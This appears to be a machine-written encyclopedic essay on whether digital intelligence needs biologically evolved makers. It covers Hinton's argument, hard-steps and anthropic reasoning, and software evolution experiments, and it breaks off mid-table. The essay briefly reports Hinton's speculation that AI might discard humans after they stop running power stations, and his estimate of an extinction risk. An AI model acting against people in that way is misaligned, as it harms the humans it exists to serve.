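# Whether intelligence needs biological evolution, and how digital intelligence can arise

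## The claim that digital intelligence needs a biological maker

Intelligence here means the ability to solve a wide range of problems and learn to solve new ones. Until the computer age, every known intelligence came from biological evolution. Digital intelligence is intelligence whose program people can copy exactly and run unchanged on different machines. Engineers produced it by making the hardware, writing the training procedures and supplying an enormous amount of human writing. Whether living creatures had to come before intelligent machines is a question for evolutionary biology and physics, and partly for philosophy.

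Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and later the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argued in May 2023 that digital intelligence needs a biological maker. He had just announced that he was leaving Google, and was speaking at MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference. In the interview as Computerworld printed it, he said that digital intelligence could not have evolved directly because it takes too much energy and too careful fabrication, so biological intelligence had to evolve first and build it. Digital intelligence could then absorb everything people ever wrote, get direct experience of the world, and perhaps leave its makers behind. Brown covered the same talk for MIT's business school in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, and quoted Hinton's remark that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution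 of intelligence". Hinton added that the machines might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, but might not after that.

The remark came in the middle of a conversation about danger, and it goes by fast. It contains six claims:

- Digital intelligence cannot evolve directly, in the way that eyes and brains did.
- The obstacles are energy and precise fabrication.
- A biological intelligence therefore has to exist first and build the digital one.
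- The new intelligence starts by learning from what people have written.
- Later it learns from the world itself.
- It may end up more intelligent than people.

The "therefore" in that list skips a step. If chips and power supplies cannot evolve, something else had to make them, and that maker had to be able to arise without a maker of its own. Living tissue can do this, but perhaps so could some stranger low-power chemistry on another planet, since nothing about energy or fabrication rules it out. The reasoning supports only the claim that the first maker had to run on little energy and grow without a factory. On Earth that maker was an ape, but the argument doesn't require one. The claim also covers only the first digital intelligence in any line, since a digital intelligence could build the next one.

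Hinton's claim is that biological intelligence has to come before digital intelligence. Brown's paraphrase, that biological intelligence "evolved to create digital intelligence", makes it sound as if evolution, which has no aims, had been working towards the computer.

### How selection and training work

Natural selection is the process in which copies vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and the next generation inherits the differences. No one chooses which variants succeed. Hinton's two obstacles matter because every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce with the materials and energy around it, and a half-formed microprocessor could not reproduce.

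A neural network is a program made up of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit adds up the signals reaching it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and becomes more or less active. On the StarTalk podcast, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Hinton explained how he would wire such a network by hand to spot a bird in a photograph. A unit in the first layer gets positive weights from a column of three pixels and negative weights from the column beside it. When the two columns are equally bright, the signals cancel. When the first column is brighter, the unit becomes active, and it has detected an edge. Units in the next layer respond to edges that meet in a point, which might be a beak, or that form a rough circle, which might be an eye. A third layer responds to a beak and an eye in the right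 positions for a head. A last unit, labelled "bird", combines the evidence from heads, feet and wingtips. A network good enough to do this for all sorts of objects might need a billion connections, which is too many to set by hand.

The weights start out random and training improves them. Hinton began with a method that raises one weight slightly, shows the network the bird again, and keeps the "mutation" if the answer gets better. This is a simple form of variation and selection, but it would take far too long with a billion weights that each need many changes. Gradient descent is much faster because it repeatedly nudges all the weights at once, each in the direction that reduces the network's error. Backpropagation uses calculus to work out those directions by passing the error backwards from the output through the layers. The calculation is possible because a digital computer holds the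 exact value of every weight.

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The network learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, and gradient descent adjusts its weights after mistakes. Hinton compares this to the early Go programs that learned to copy expert players' moves, and he thinks a system that only copies experts will never get much better than they are. In reinforcement learning, the system instead tries something and gets a reward signal that indicates how well it did but not what the right answer was. This is much less information per attempt, as Hinton pointed out, but no human has to know the right answer in advance. In self-play, for instance, the reward comes from winning games against versions of the same program.

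The last distinction is between digital and analog hardware. Digital circuits treat every signal as one of two states, so the same program gives the same result on any machine that can run it. Analog hardware computes with continuous quantities such as voltages. It can use far less power, but what it learns depends on the quirks of the particular device. Brains are analog in this sense. In the abstract of his MIT lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) wrote that digital computers require "high energy and precise fabrication", but in return a model can outlast any machine that runs it. Learning tied to one piece of hardware, which he calls mortal computation, is lost when that hardware fails.

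### Three senses of "necessary"

People who say that intelligence needs evolution can mean at least three things, and arguments for one often don't support the others.

Historical necessity, the sense in Hinton's remark, is the claim that an evolved creature must exist before any digital intelligence can. For example, anyone who found a working laptop on a distant moon would infer that a living thing, or something descended from a living thing's work, had made it, because no natural process purifies silicon, etches circuits into it and connects it to a steady current.

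Necessity of method is the claim that intelligence can be built only by a process of variation and selection. For example, an engineer might give up on designing or training a mind and instead breed programs inside a computer, copying the better ones with small random changes. If she thinks no other method could succeed, she believes in the necessity of method, whatever she thinks about where computers come from.

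Constitutive necessity is the claim that nothing without a history of selection counts as thinking or meaning anything. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan defended a view of this kind in the 1980s. A heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping blood, and Millikan thinks beliefs get their content in a broadly similar way. If a cloud of molecules happened to form an exact double of a living person, then on her account the double would have no beliefs or hopes, however it behaved, because nothing in its past had given its inner states a function.

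Hinton holds the historical claim and rejects the rest. He does not think variation and selection is the only way to build intelligence, since he dismisses the one-mutation-at-a-time method as hopelessly slow and credits backpropagation with the success of modern systems. He also does not think a mind must have a history of selection. In the 2023 abstract, he wrote that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and that digital intelligences "did not evolve". When a StarTalk host asked whether machines could ever learn to think, he replied that they already do.

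Other combinations are just as coherent. Someone could insist that only selection produces intelligence and still allow that, on some unusual planet, self-copying electronic structures competed and evolved with no living maker. That person accepts the necessity of method and denies the historical kind. A follower of Millikan could grant that engineers will one day build a machine that beats people at every task, by whatever method they like, and still deny that the machine means anything by its output. (Whether she has to deny it depends on whether training itself counts as a form of selection, which is a hard question in its own right.)

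Nobody needs these distinctions for animals, because all three things are true of them at once: evolution made them, selection was the method, and they have a selective history. Only with machines can one be true without the others, and it is easy to move from "our minds evolved" to "minds must evolve" without noticing.

The claims also call for different kinds of evidence. Historical necessity depends on physics and chemistry, specifically on how much energy a digital circuit uses and whether anything short of a factory could produce one. A single intelligent system produced by another method would refute the necessity of method, and gradient descent appears to have produced several already. No experiment could settle the constitutive claim, because its defenders and opponents would predict the same behaviour from the same machine. Roughly this problem exasperates Hinton, who studied philosophy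 at Cambridge and told StarTalk that philosophers who disagree can't run an experiment as physicists can.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it has any experience, is a separate question from whether it is intelligent, which concerns what it can work out and learn. Hinton now answers yes to both, sometimes together. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, reported him saying of current AI models, "I believe they're already conscious", and then that people will have to accept that "intelligence isn't just biological". A reader can accept the remark about intelligence while rejecting the one about consciousness.

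Hinton bases his argument for machine experience on a view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, when a drunk man says he has the subjective experience of pink elephants, he means that his senses are misleading him, and he is describing what would have to be out there for them to be right, not objects in a private inner theatre. Hinton applies this to a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm, which points to the wrong place because there is a prism in front of the lens. Suppose someone explains about the prism, and the chatbot replies that the object is really straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it off to one side. Hinton argues that the chatbot is using the phrase exactly as people do, and so it had the experience. The argument depends mostly on this last step, from using the phrase correctly to having the experience, but a system that learned to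 talk from human text would pick up the correct use whether or not it had experiences.

Critics have attacked that step. Kantrowitz cites the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who compared belief in a conscious language model to being taken in by a very convincing deepfake. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called language models "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings. Both may be right about consciousness, but their objections don't address what the systems can do. In late May 2026, an AI proved a theorem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open, using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply, and the proof is equally good whether or not the system felt anything.

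### Where people disagree, and what Hinton says now

Critics have mostly targeted Hinton's claims about things other than hardware. Researchers who evolve programs inside computers come closest to opposing him on direct evolution, but their programs run on machines that people built and power. Their results therefore concern how programs can be developed and do not refute his point about the origins of digital intelligence.

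The use of human writing as a starting material is more contested. Marcus cited Pope Leo XIV, who said in May 2026 that "true comprehension comes from experience, not text approximation". This is an objection to learning from text alone and does not imply that the learner must have evolved. A robot with long experience of the world would seem to meet it. The leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make a more technical case that systems should learn mainly from their own experience. Hinton's view is close to theirs. At a lecture in October 2023, he said that neural networks could learn much faster if they manipulated the physical world, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*.

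Hinton expects machines to become more intelligent than people, largely because copies of one model can study different data and pool what they learn. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the particular figure Huang called unscientific was Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. That estimate is a separate claim, because machines could become more intelligent than people without wiping them out.

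Hinton has kept the core of his 2023 remark in later talks. In June 2025 he lectured in Bristol under the title he had used at MIT, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page. At Queen's University in January 2026 he described the trade-off in reverse. In the wording of a summary on the website Stellar Moments (2026), he said that a designer who gives up immortality gets energy efficiency and ease of fabrication. He had named the same two factors at EmTech as the obstacles to direct evolution.

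He has changed his account of what comes after human text, though. In 2023 he said the next stage was direct experience of the world. By February 2026 he was describing another source of improvement that needs no new outside data. A model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of its beliefs. Either a belief or the reasoning must be wrong, and the model can learn from the conflict. In New York he said that language models could get "hugely smarter without a lot more data" this way, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed. Consistent beliefs can still be false, so this looks more like a supplement to contact with the world than a replacement for it, except in fields such as mathematics, where a system can check its own conclusions.

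Hinton's tone about evolution has also shifted. In the 2023 abstract, he treated it as mildly good news that digital intelligences did not evolve, because he expected this to make them less prone to religion and war. In New York he traced human nastiness towards outsiders to millions of years of competition between bands of chimps, and said that the race between companies to build the smartest AI would also produce beings that are not nice to us. A profile by CEOInterviews quotes him calling for "intelligent design of these beings" in place of design by economic competition. If that comparison holds, "did not evolve" is still true of the chips, but it fits less well for the systems that companies choose to keep, copy and build on.

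## Why natural selection came first, and how hard it was for it to produce intelligence

Hinton's case for a biological maker rests on energy and fabrication. An older argument, based on complexity alone, leads to almost the same conclusion. A designer clever enough to build an intelligent machine is very complicated, and needs explaining at least as much as the machine does. If an earlier designer built it, that designer needs explaining too. The regress stops only at an intelligence that nobody designed. The biologist Richard Dawkins made this argument famous in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). He used it against the belief that a god designed living things, but it works just as well against an endless line of robots built by other robots.

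Only a process that can build complicated, working things without foresight can stop the regress. Cumulative selection, in which each generation starts from the successes of the last, is the only known process of this kind. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum gives the example of gazelles in Nautilus' *How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?* A calf that happens to have longer legs outruns the lions and has calves of its own, without anyone having to know in advance that long legs would help.

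Kershenbaum also considers an exception, in which an alien civilisation seeds a planet with robots that redesign their own offspring. A robot gazelle, for example, would give its young longer legs. These robots would bypass natural selection in its usual form, though they would still compete with one another and face trade-offs. But the civilisation that built the first robots would itself have arisen through natural selection, earlier and on another planet, so the regress argument still holds.

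### Chance and self-organisation

Chance alone could in principle produce anything, but complicated things would take far too long. Someone typing at random with 26 letters and a space bar has about one chance in 10<sup>40</sup> of producing a particular 28-character line from *Hamlet* in one attempt. Dawkins wrote a program that copied a random string with occasional errors, kept whichever copy was closest to the line, and repeated the process. It produced the line within a few dozen generations. He acknowledged that the program is misleading as a model of evolution because it compares every copy with a finished target. Natural selection has no target, so every intermediate stage of a brain had to be useful, or at least not too harmful, at the time.

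Self-organisation is a more serious rival to natural selection, but no one has shown it building up a long series of useful adaptations by itself. Snowflakes and sand ripples get their order from physical laws, without copying or selection, and the biologist Stuart Kauffman has argued that networks of reacting chemicals settle into orderly patterns in a similar way. But a snowflake's shape serves no function, and later snowflakes do not inherit any improvement. Self-organisation can still supply patterns for selection to work on.

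Luck may still have been essential at the start. Selection cannot begin until something makes copies of itself that vary and pass on their differences, so chemistry and luck had to produce the first copier. The regress argument does not explain how that happened, and nobody knows how much luck it took. It presumably took much less than producing a mind by chance would have, since a molecule that copies itself is far simpler than a mind that designs things.

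Like Hinton's argument, this one does not require carbon or cells, since anything that copies itself with inherited variation could stop the regress. To show that biological evolution had to come first, one must also show that digital circuits could not have copied themselves in this way, which is a question of physics and manufacturing.

### How selection builds a brain, and why it usually doesn't

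Genes affect how nerve cells grow, connect and change with experience, so a mutation can alter behaviour. If the altered animal leaves more offspring, the mutation spreads and later mutations build on it. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) traces the beginnings of intelligence to microbes, whose membranes respond electrically to changes around them. Nerve cells later used this electrical response to carry signals. Even animals with a loose net of nerve cells and no brain can learn simple things.

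Selection mostly improved the capacity to learn. A child becomes competent in a few years, but Hannun (2021) points out in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* that the genome allowing this took nearly four billion years to evolve.

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses around a fifth of its energy at rest. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, add that cleverer animals often mature more slowly, and that in a very deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. A mussel fixed to a rock has few decisions to make, so a slightly better brain would mostly make it need more food. Selection favours intelligence only where it leads to more offspring despite these drawbacks, and in most lineages it apparently never did.

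*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) ranks general intelligence among the least successful strategies in the history of life. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen, have lasted about 2.7 to 3.5 billion years, while *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 300,000. The comparison is a bit unfair, because it compares an enormous group of organisms with a single young species that has not had time to last longer, but it does show that life can do very well without intelligence.

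### From evolved minds to engineered ones

If a process with no foresight produced intelligence, then engineers who have foresight should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument from 1976 onwards, and compared it to flight: birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put it in two premises. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, then people can probably do it before long. Shulman and Bostrom split the second of these to expose what it assumes, which gives four premises:

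- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution.
- If it is not hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Hardly any scientist disputes that evolution produced human intelligence. Chalmers makes the stronger claim that it did so "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which rules out divine help and, he notes, extraordinary amounts of luck. This addition makes the rest of the argument easier to accept, but it assumes from the start that human evolution did not depend on extraordinary luck.

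There is some support for inferring that engineers can produce intelligence because evolution did. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of its selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. It also gets stuck on designs that are better than any slight variation on them but worse than some quite different design. An engineer can aim at intelligence directly and start again from scratch. However, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, someone who is optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need evolution in the argument, since good engineers might solve problems that blind selection never could. They also conclude that rerunning evolution on computers at its original scale would be out of reach even after another century of faster chips.

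Events have partly overtaken the argument as a forecast. In 2010 Chalmers thought that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Sixteen years later, trained networks are proving theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, and their success does not depend on how easily brains evolve. The premise that intelligence evolves easily now matters because it affects where digital intelligence can arise. If every line of digital intelligence needs an evolved maker at its start, such lines can begin only where makers evolve, which could be on most planets with life or almost none.

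### The observation selection effect

We can't safely infer that intelligence evolves easily from the fact that it evolved on Earth, the only living planet anyone has examined. Observers can only find themselves where observers came to exist, however rarely that happens, and the resulting bias is called an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom describe a world in which evolution needs so much luck that only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> living planets produces human-level intelligence. Every civilisation in that world would still find that evolution had produced it.

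Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also take your own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

An example shows how much they differ. Suppose a million planets have life, and you think you are equally likely to live in an easy world, where intelligence evolves on one in ten of them, or a hard world, where it evolves on one in 100,000. Suppose also that all civilisations are the same size and that their members have evidence much like yours.

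| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with life | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Planets where intelligence evolves | 100,000 | 10 |
| Civilisations that find evolution produced them | 100% | 100% |
| Probability before considering your existence | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under Self-Sampling alone | 50% | 50% |
| Probability with Self-Indication added | 99.99% | 0.01% |

Under Self-Sampling, your existence is no evidence about whether you live in the easy world or the hard one, because every member of the reference class in either world would see the same thing. Under Self-Indication, the easy world becomes 10,000 times as likely relative to the hard one, because it has 10,000 times as many observers in your position. That would rescue the argument of Moravec and Chalmers without any fossil evidence.

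The Self-Indication Assumption seems to rescue the argument too easily, and Shulman and Bostrom show what accepting it involves. Suppose that, if intelligence is hard to evolve, it arises on only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. The assumption then favours easy intelligence so strongly that even if biologists had evidence favouring the hard world by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts it should bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy one. It also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like you, if you initially gave that any positive probability. But the assumption doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few civilisations would arise as late in their planet's life as ours did, so our late arrival suggests that intelligence takes billions of years to evolve but does so fairly reliably.

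Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reject both the bias towards crowded universes and Self-Sampling as a complete rule. They imagine a reasoner called Alice and multiply the probability that someone with exactly her memories exists by the probability that, out of everyone who exists, she is the one reasoning. A universe with ten times the people is ten times as likely to contain an Alice, but she is a tenth as likely to be the one reasoning, so the two effects cancel. Applied to the worlds in the table, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, this method leaves the odds at 50%. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class does not change substantive conclusions if the class is large enough, but so far they have given only intuitive arguments for this and left the formal theory for later.

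On two of these three approaches, the fact that people evolved does not alone settle the question. Other facts about life on Earth can still help, because observers could have existed without them. Shulman and Bostrom use bat-style echolocation as an example. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Human existence doesn't depend on echolocation, so finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

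### Clever animals outside the human line

People could have evolved without crows, elephants or octopuses, just as they could have without echolocation. A crow called Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jars and carry shells around as shields. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Natural selection therefore produced complex learning and tool use from that starting point more than once.

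The bird case was less certain until recently, because birds and mammals might have inherited the circuits behind their intelligence from a shared ancestor about 320 million years ago. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a decades-long dispute. In the 1960s, Harvey Karten compared adult brains and found that a lumpy region of the bird forebrain contained circuits like those of the mammalian neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that handles reasoning and language. He concluded that both groups had inherited these circuits from their shared ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos, found that the two structures grow from different places, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

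In February 2025 the journal *Science* published studies that combined the two methods. Fernando García-Moreno's team tracked developing neurons in chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits looked very similar in birds and mammals but had formed at different times, in different orders and in different regions. A second team, at Heidelberg, catalogued the cell types in the bird forebrain and found similar circuits made from different neurons. According to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, birds kept most of the inhibitory neurons (which quieten signals) that other vertebrates have, but their excitatory neurons (which pass signals on) evolved in their own way.

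This is good evidence that selection built advanced vertebrate intelligence at least twice, though not from scratch. A third study found that mice, chickens and humans share some of the DNA that controls how these regions develop. Shulman and Bostrom warned of this kind of shared inheritance in 2012, using eyes as their example. Eyes evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins and control genes already present in a common ancestor. If some obscure feature of the early worm made all later intelligence possible, and that feature took extraordinary luck to evolve, then crows and octopuses inherited it too. Octopuses share far fewer inherited features with people than birds do, but those features still include neurons.

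The step from crow-like to human intelligence may also have been hard. Chess programs beat every human at chess without being a step towards anything more general, and a crow's way of thinking might be a similar dead end. No other living species has reached the human level, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to get there may take over the niche and prevent a second, as humans may have done to the Neanderthals. Convergence does make it unlikely that the bottleneck was between simple nervous systems and crow-like brains.

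### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the dates of events in Earth's history point to intelligence being very rare. People appeared roughly halfway through the time the Sun allows for life on Earth, which he took to be about 10 billion years. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, people should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. Carter assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the two times were about equal. He therefore preferred the remaining possibility, that intelligence typically needs far longer than any star provides. Almost every planet then runs out of time, and in the rare cases where intelligence does evolve in time, it often appears quite late.

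In this model the delay comes from a few hard steps, each of which Carter's later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes as "against the odds within the allowed time". The economist Robin Hanson compared these steps to picking locks. A person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the three hardest would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. Among people who succeed, the three hard locks all take about the same time, roughly a quarter of an hour each, because anyone who needed longer failed. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would look no different. We therefore cannot tell how hard the hard steps were from the history of a planet where intelligence evolved.

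It can give a rough idea of how many there were. If a planet stays habitable for a time *t*<sub>h</sub> and completes all *n* hard steps, then on average step number *m* happens at

*m* × *t*<sub>h</sub> / (*n* + 1).

With one hard step, successful planets finish on average halfway through the window, which matched Carter's original figures. Later climate models suggest that rising heat or a lack of carbon dioxide will end complex life in only 1 to 2 billion years. That puts humans about 80% of the way through, which fits four steps, but this only loosely constrains the number. The share of successful planets that finish within the first 80% of their window is 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 41% for four steps, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty. So there could have been a handful of hard steps, but not hundreds. Shulman and Bostrom add that probably no more than one occurred in the 6 million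 years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

Carter's candidates were the genetic code and the final development of the human brain. Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists, all of which included the origin of life and the origin of *Homo sapiens*. The other popular choices were photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, and animals. These five events are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts, with gaps that differ by a factor of only two or three.

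The origin of life may have been an unlikely step even though it happened early. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) cites an estimate that the last common ancestor of everything now alive lived about 4.2 billion years ago, when the Earth was only a few hundred million years old. But if intelligence takes billions of years to follow, planets where life starts late never produce observers, so observers will tend to find that life started early on their own planet even if life is rare. Brewer and colleagues also conclude that the early date does not rule out life being rare.

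### Waiting for oxygen

Carter could think of no particular reason why intelligence would have taken so long to appear if it evolves easily, so he dismissed the idea that it does. Mills and colleagues, who include specialists in how life and the Earth's surface changed together, think the delay has a fairly obvious explanation, since the planet was unfit for people for most of its history. They estimate that humans need air with at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. Before about 2.4 billion years ago there was almost no oxygen, which ruled out animals and probably complex cells. If each step had to wait for the right conditions, people could have evolved late even if no step was improbable.

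They also question the main reason for thinking the candidate steps improbable, which is that each seems to have happened only once. Plant cells gained the ability to photosynthesise when an ancestor absorbed a cyanobacterium, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know they had existed. In other cases, the first success may have prevented a second. For example, after photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, most of the Earth's surface no longer had the oxygen-free conditions in which life began.

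Mills and colleagues say they have not refuted the hard-steps model. They acknowledge that their alternative works only if the rise of oxygen was itself likely; otherwise, the unlikely step is geological rather than biological. Oxygen also helps less to explain the last step, the evolution of humans, since the air was breathable for some 400 million years before anyone made fire. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years, and so he counts humans as a hard step. But that period is much shorter than the billions of years by which the model defines "hard", so it seems weak support for his conclusion.

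Watson otherwise accepts a good deal of the criticism. He adds waiting periods to the model, during which the planet is still changing and the next step cannot happen. If these total Δ, the average time of the last step becomes

(*n* × *t*<sub>h</sub> + Δ) / (*n* + 1).

If Earth is habitable for 5.7 billion years and delays take up 1.5 billion of them, humans would be expected to arrive after 4.3 billion years with two hard steps, or 4.65 billion with three. They actually arrived after about 4.55 billion, so allowing for delays lowers the best fit from four steps to between two and three. Besides humans, Watson's preferred candidates for hard steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells. Hanson, replying to Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, still thinks that roughly three to nine hard steps explain most of the facts reasonably well, or fewer if delays took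 up part of the time.

So the disagreement has narrowed to how much of the delay was waiting and how much was luck. Earth's history alone may never settle that, but observations of other planets might. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson expects astronomers will almost certainly find none. He warns that some chemical processes make oxygen without life, so astronomers should look for methane as well. The two gases destroy each other, so both last only where something keeps replacing them.

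## Evolving intelligence inside a computer

Researchers can't rerun the history of life to see how often it leads to intelligence, but since the 1950s they have run evolution on a small scale in software. A generation there can take a fraction of a second, and the computer can record every mutation. These experiments test whether selection can build intelligent programs without anyone working out how they should function, and give some idea of how much computing that would take.

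### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is a search program that keeps a population of candidates, varies them and retains the better ones. The candidates might be wing shapes, timetables or other programs. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, used a simple version with a population of between 100 and 1,000 short programs. It repeats four steps:

1. Delete the oldest program in the population.
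2. Pick ten programs at random and find the one that scores best on a test.
3. Copy that program.
4. Change the copy at random, for example by adding an instruction, removing one or altering a number, and put it into the population.

The algorithm copies a high-scoring program many times before that program becomes the oldest and disappears, so its instructions spread. Whoever sets up the algorithm has to choose how to encode a candidate as a string of symbols, how copying and mutation work, and how to score the results, using a rule called the fitness function. In nature, nobody makes these choices. Cells evolved their own copying machinery, and an organism's score is the number of offspring it leaves.

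Hannun puts the ways of producing machine intelligence in order, according to how much the designer builds in at the start.

| Starting point | What the designer supplies | What has to appear by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent evolution | A simple world with fixed rules | Copying, mutation and selection, and then everything that follows |
| Meta-evolutionary algorithm | Programs that already copy themselves, with starting rules for encoding, reproduction and scoring | Better programs and better rules |
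| Evolutionary algorithm | Fixed rules for encoding, reproduction and scoring | Better programs |
| Machine learning | One network design and a training method, usually gradient descent | The network's weights |

Every built-in choice rules out some outcomes, which might include intelligence, but leaving choices open makes the search longer because the computer spends more time on programs that do nothing interesting. According to Hannun, the best starting point minimises *A* + *T*, where *A* is the total size of the designer's assumptions and *T* is the computing time needed to reach intelligence. Nobody knows how to measure *A* and *T* on a common scale, so the formula describes the trade-off but doesn't identify the best starting point.

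Hannun guesses that the best place to start is a meta-evolutionary algorithm that begins with something like the first large many-celled organisms. They appeared about 3.5 billion years after the Earth formed, so a simulation that begins there skips most of Earth's history, and they were still simple enough for biologists to understand fairly well. Starting at a lower level would also require a huge simulation with few assumptions, in which it can be hard to tell whether anything is evolving.

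### Programs that compete to copy themselves

In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli used one of the first electronic computers, in Princeton, to let numbers copy themselves along a row of memory cells and collide with one another. Some formed groups that copied together. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, in which the descendants of one hand-written, self-copying program competed for memory and processor time. Mutation soon produced parasites, short programs that lacked copying code and ran their neighbours' instead. But selection in Tierra favoured only copying, and shorter programs copied faster, so the programs mostly got shorter.

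Avida, a later system, also rewarded programs for doing logic. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 identical copies of a 50-instruction program. Fifteen of those instructions copied the program and the other 35 did nothing. Copying sometimes introduced errors. A program that carried out one of nine logic functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros got more processor time, and so copied itself sooner. The simplest functions doubled its speed, while the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32.

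EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Avida's language had only one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. A program needs at least five NANDs to perform EQU, plus instructions to move the data around, and the shortest one the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
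|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they produced more variants, about 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million where all nine functions were rewarded. Rewarding several simpler functions mattered because selection then preserved code that EQU could later reuse, though no particular one of those functions was essential.

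Lenski and colleagues followed one successful population in detail. The first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation, but removing any one of 35 instructions destroyed the function. The parent had just acquired a mutation that broke its ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the successful program, it could no longer perform EQU. A mutation that was very harmful when it occurred was therefore necessary for EQU one step later.

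This is much better evidence for cumulative selection than Dawkins's *Hamlet* program, which had a fixed target. It is weaker evidence that software evolution can keep going, because the researchers rewarded nine tasks and the population they followed eventually performed all nine. After that, a program could gain an advantage only by copying itself more efficiently.

### Copying that starts from random code

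Tierra and Avida both began with a program that someone had written, whereas Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible values of a byte are instructions in the small language they used. In each round the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a single program that could overwrite itself, and then split it in two again. The experiment had no fitness function or goal.

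In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves over their partners took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The rate was about the same when the researchers switched off random mutation, which left the programs' effects on one another as the only source of change. To check whether copiers had been there from the start, the researchers compared these runs with ones where they planted a hand-written copier. Takeovers happened within the first 128 rounds in 22% of the planted runs, but in only 0.3% of the others. They concluded that self-copying programs arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

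In July 2026 a team that included some of the same researchers withdrew part of that conclusion (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, *BFF*). The 2024 experiments could detect a copier only after it had spread. The 2026 team used a test that recognises a single copier, and counted how many programs each method went through before the first copier appeared.

| Method | Programs tested, on average, before the first self-copier |
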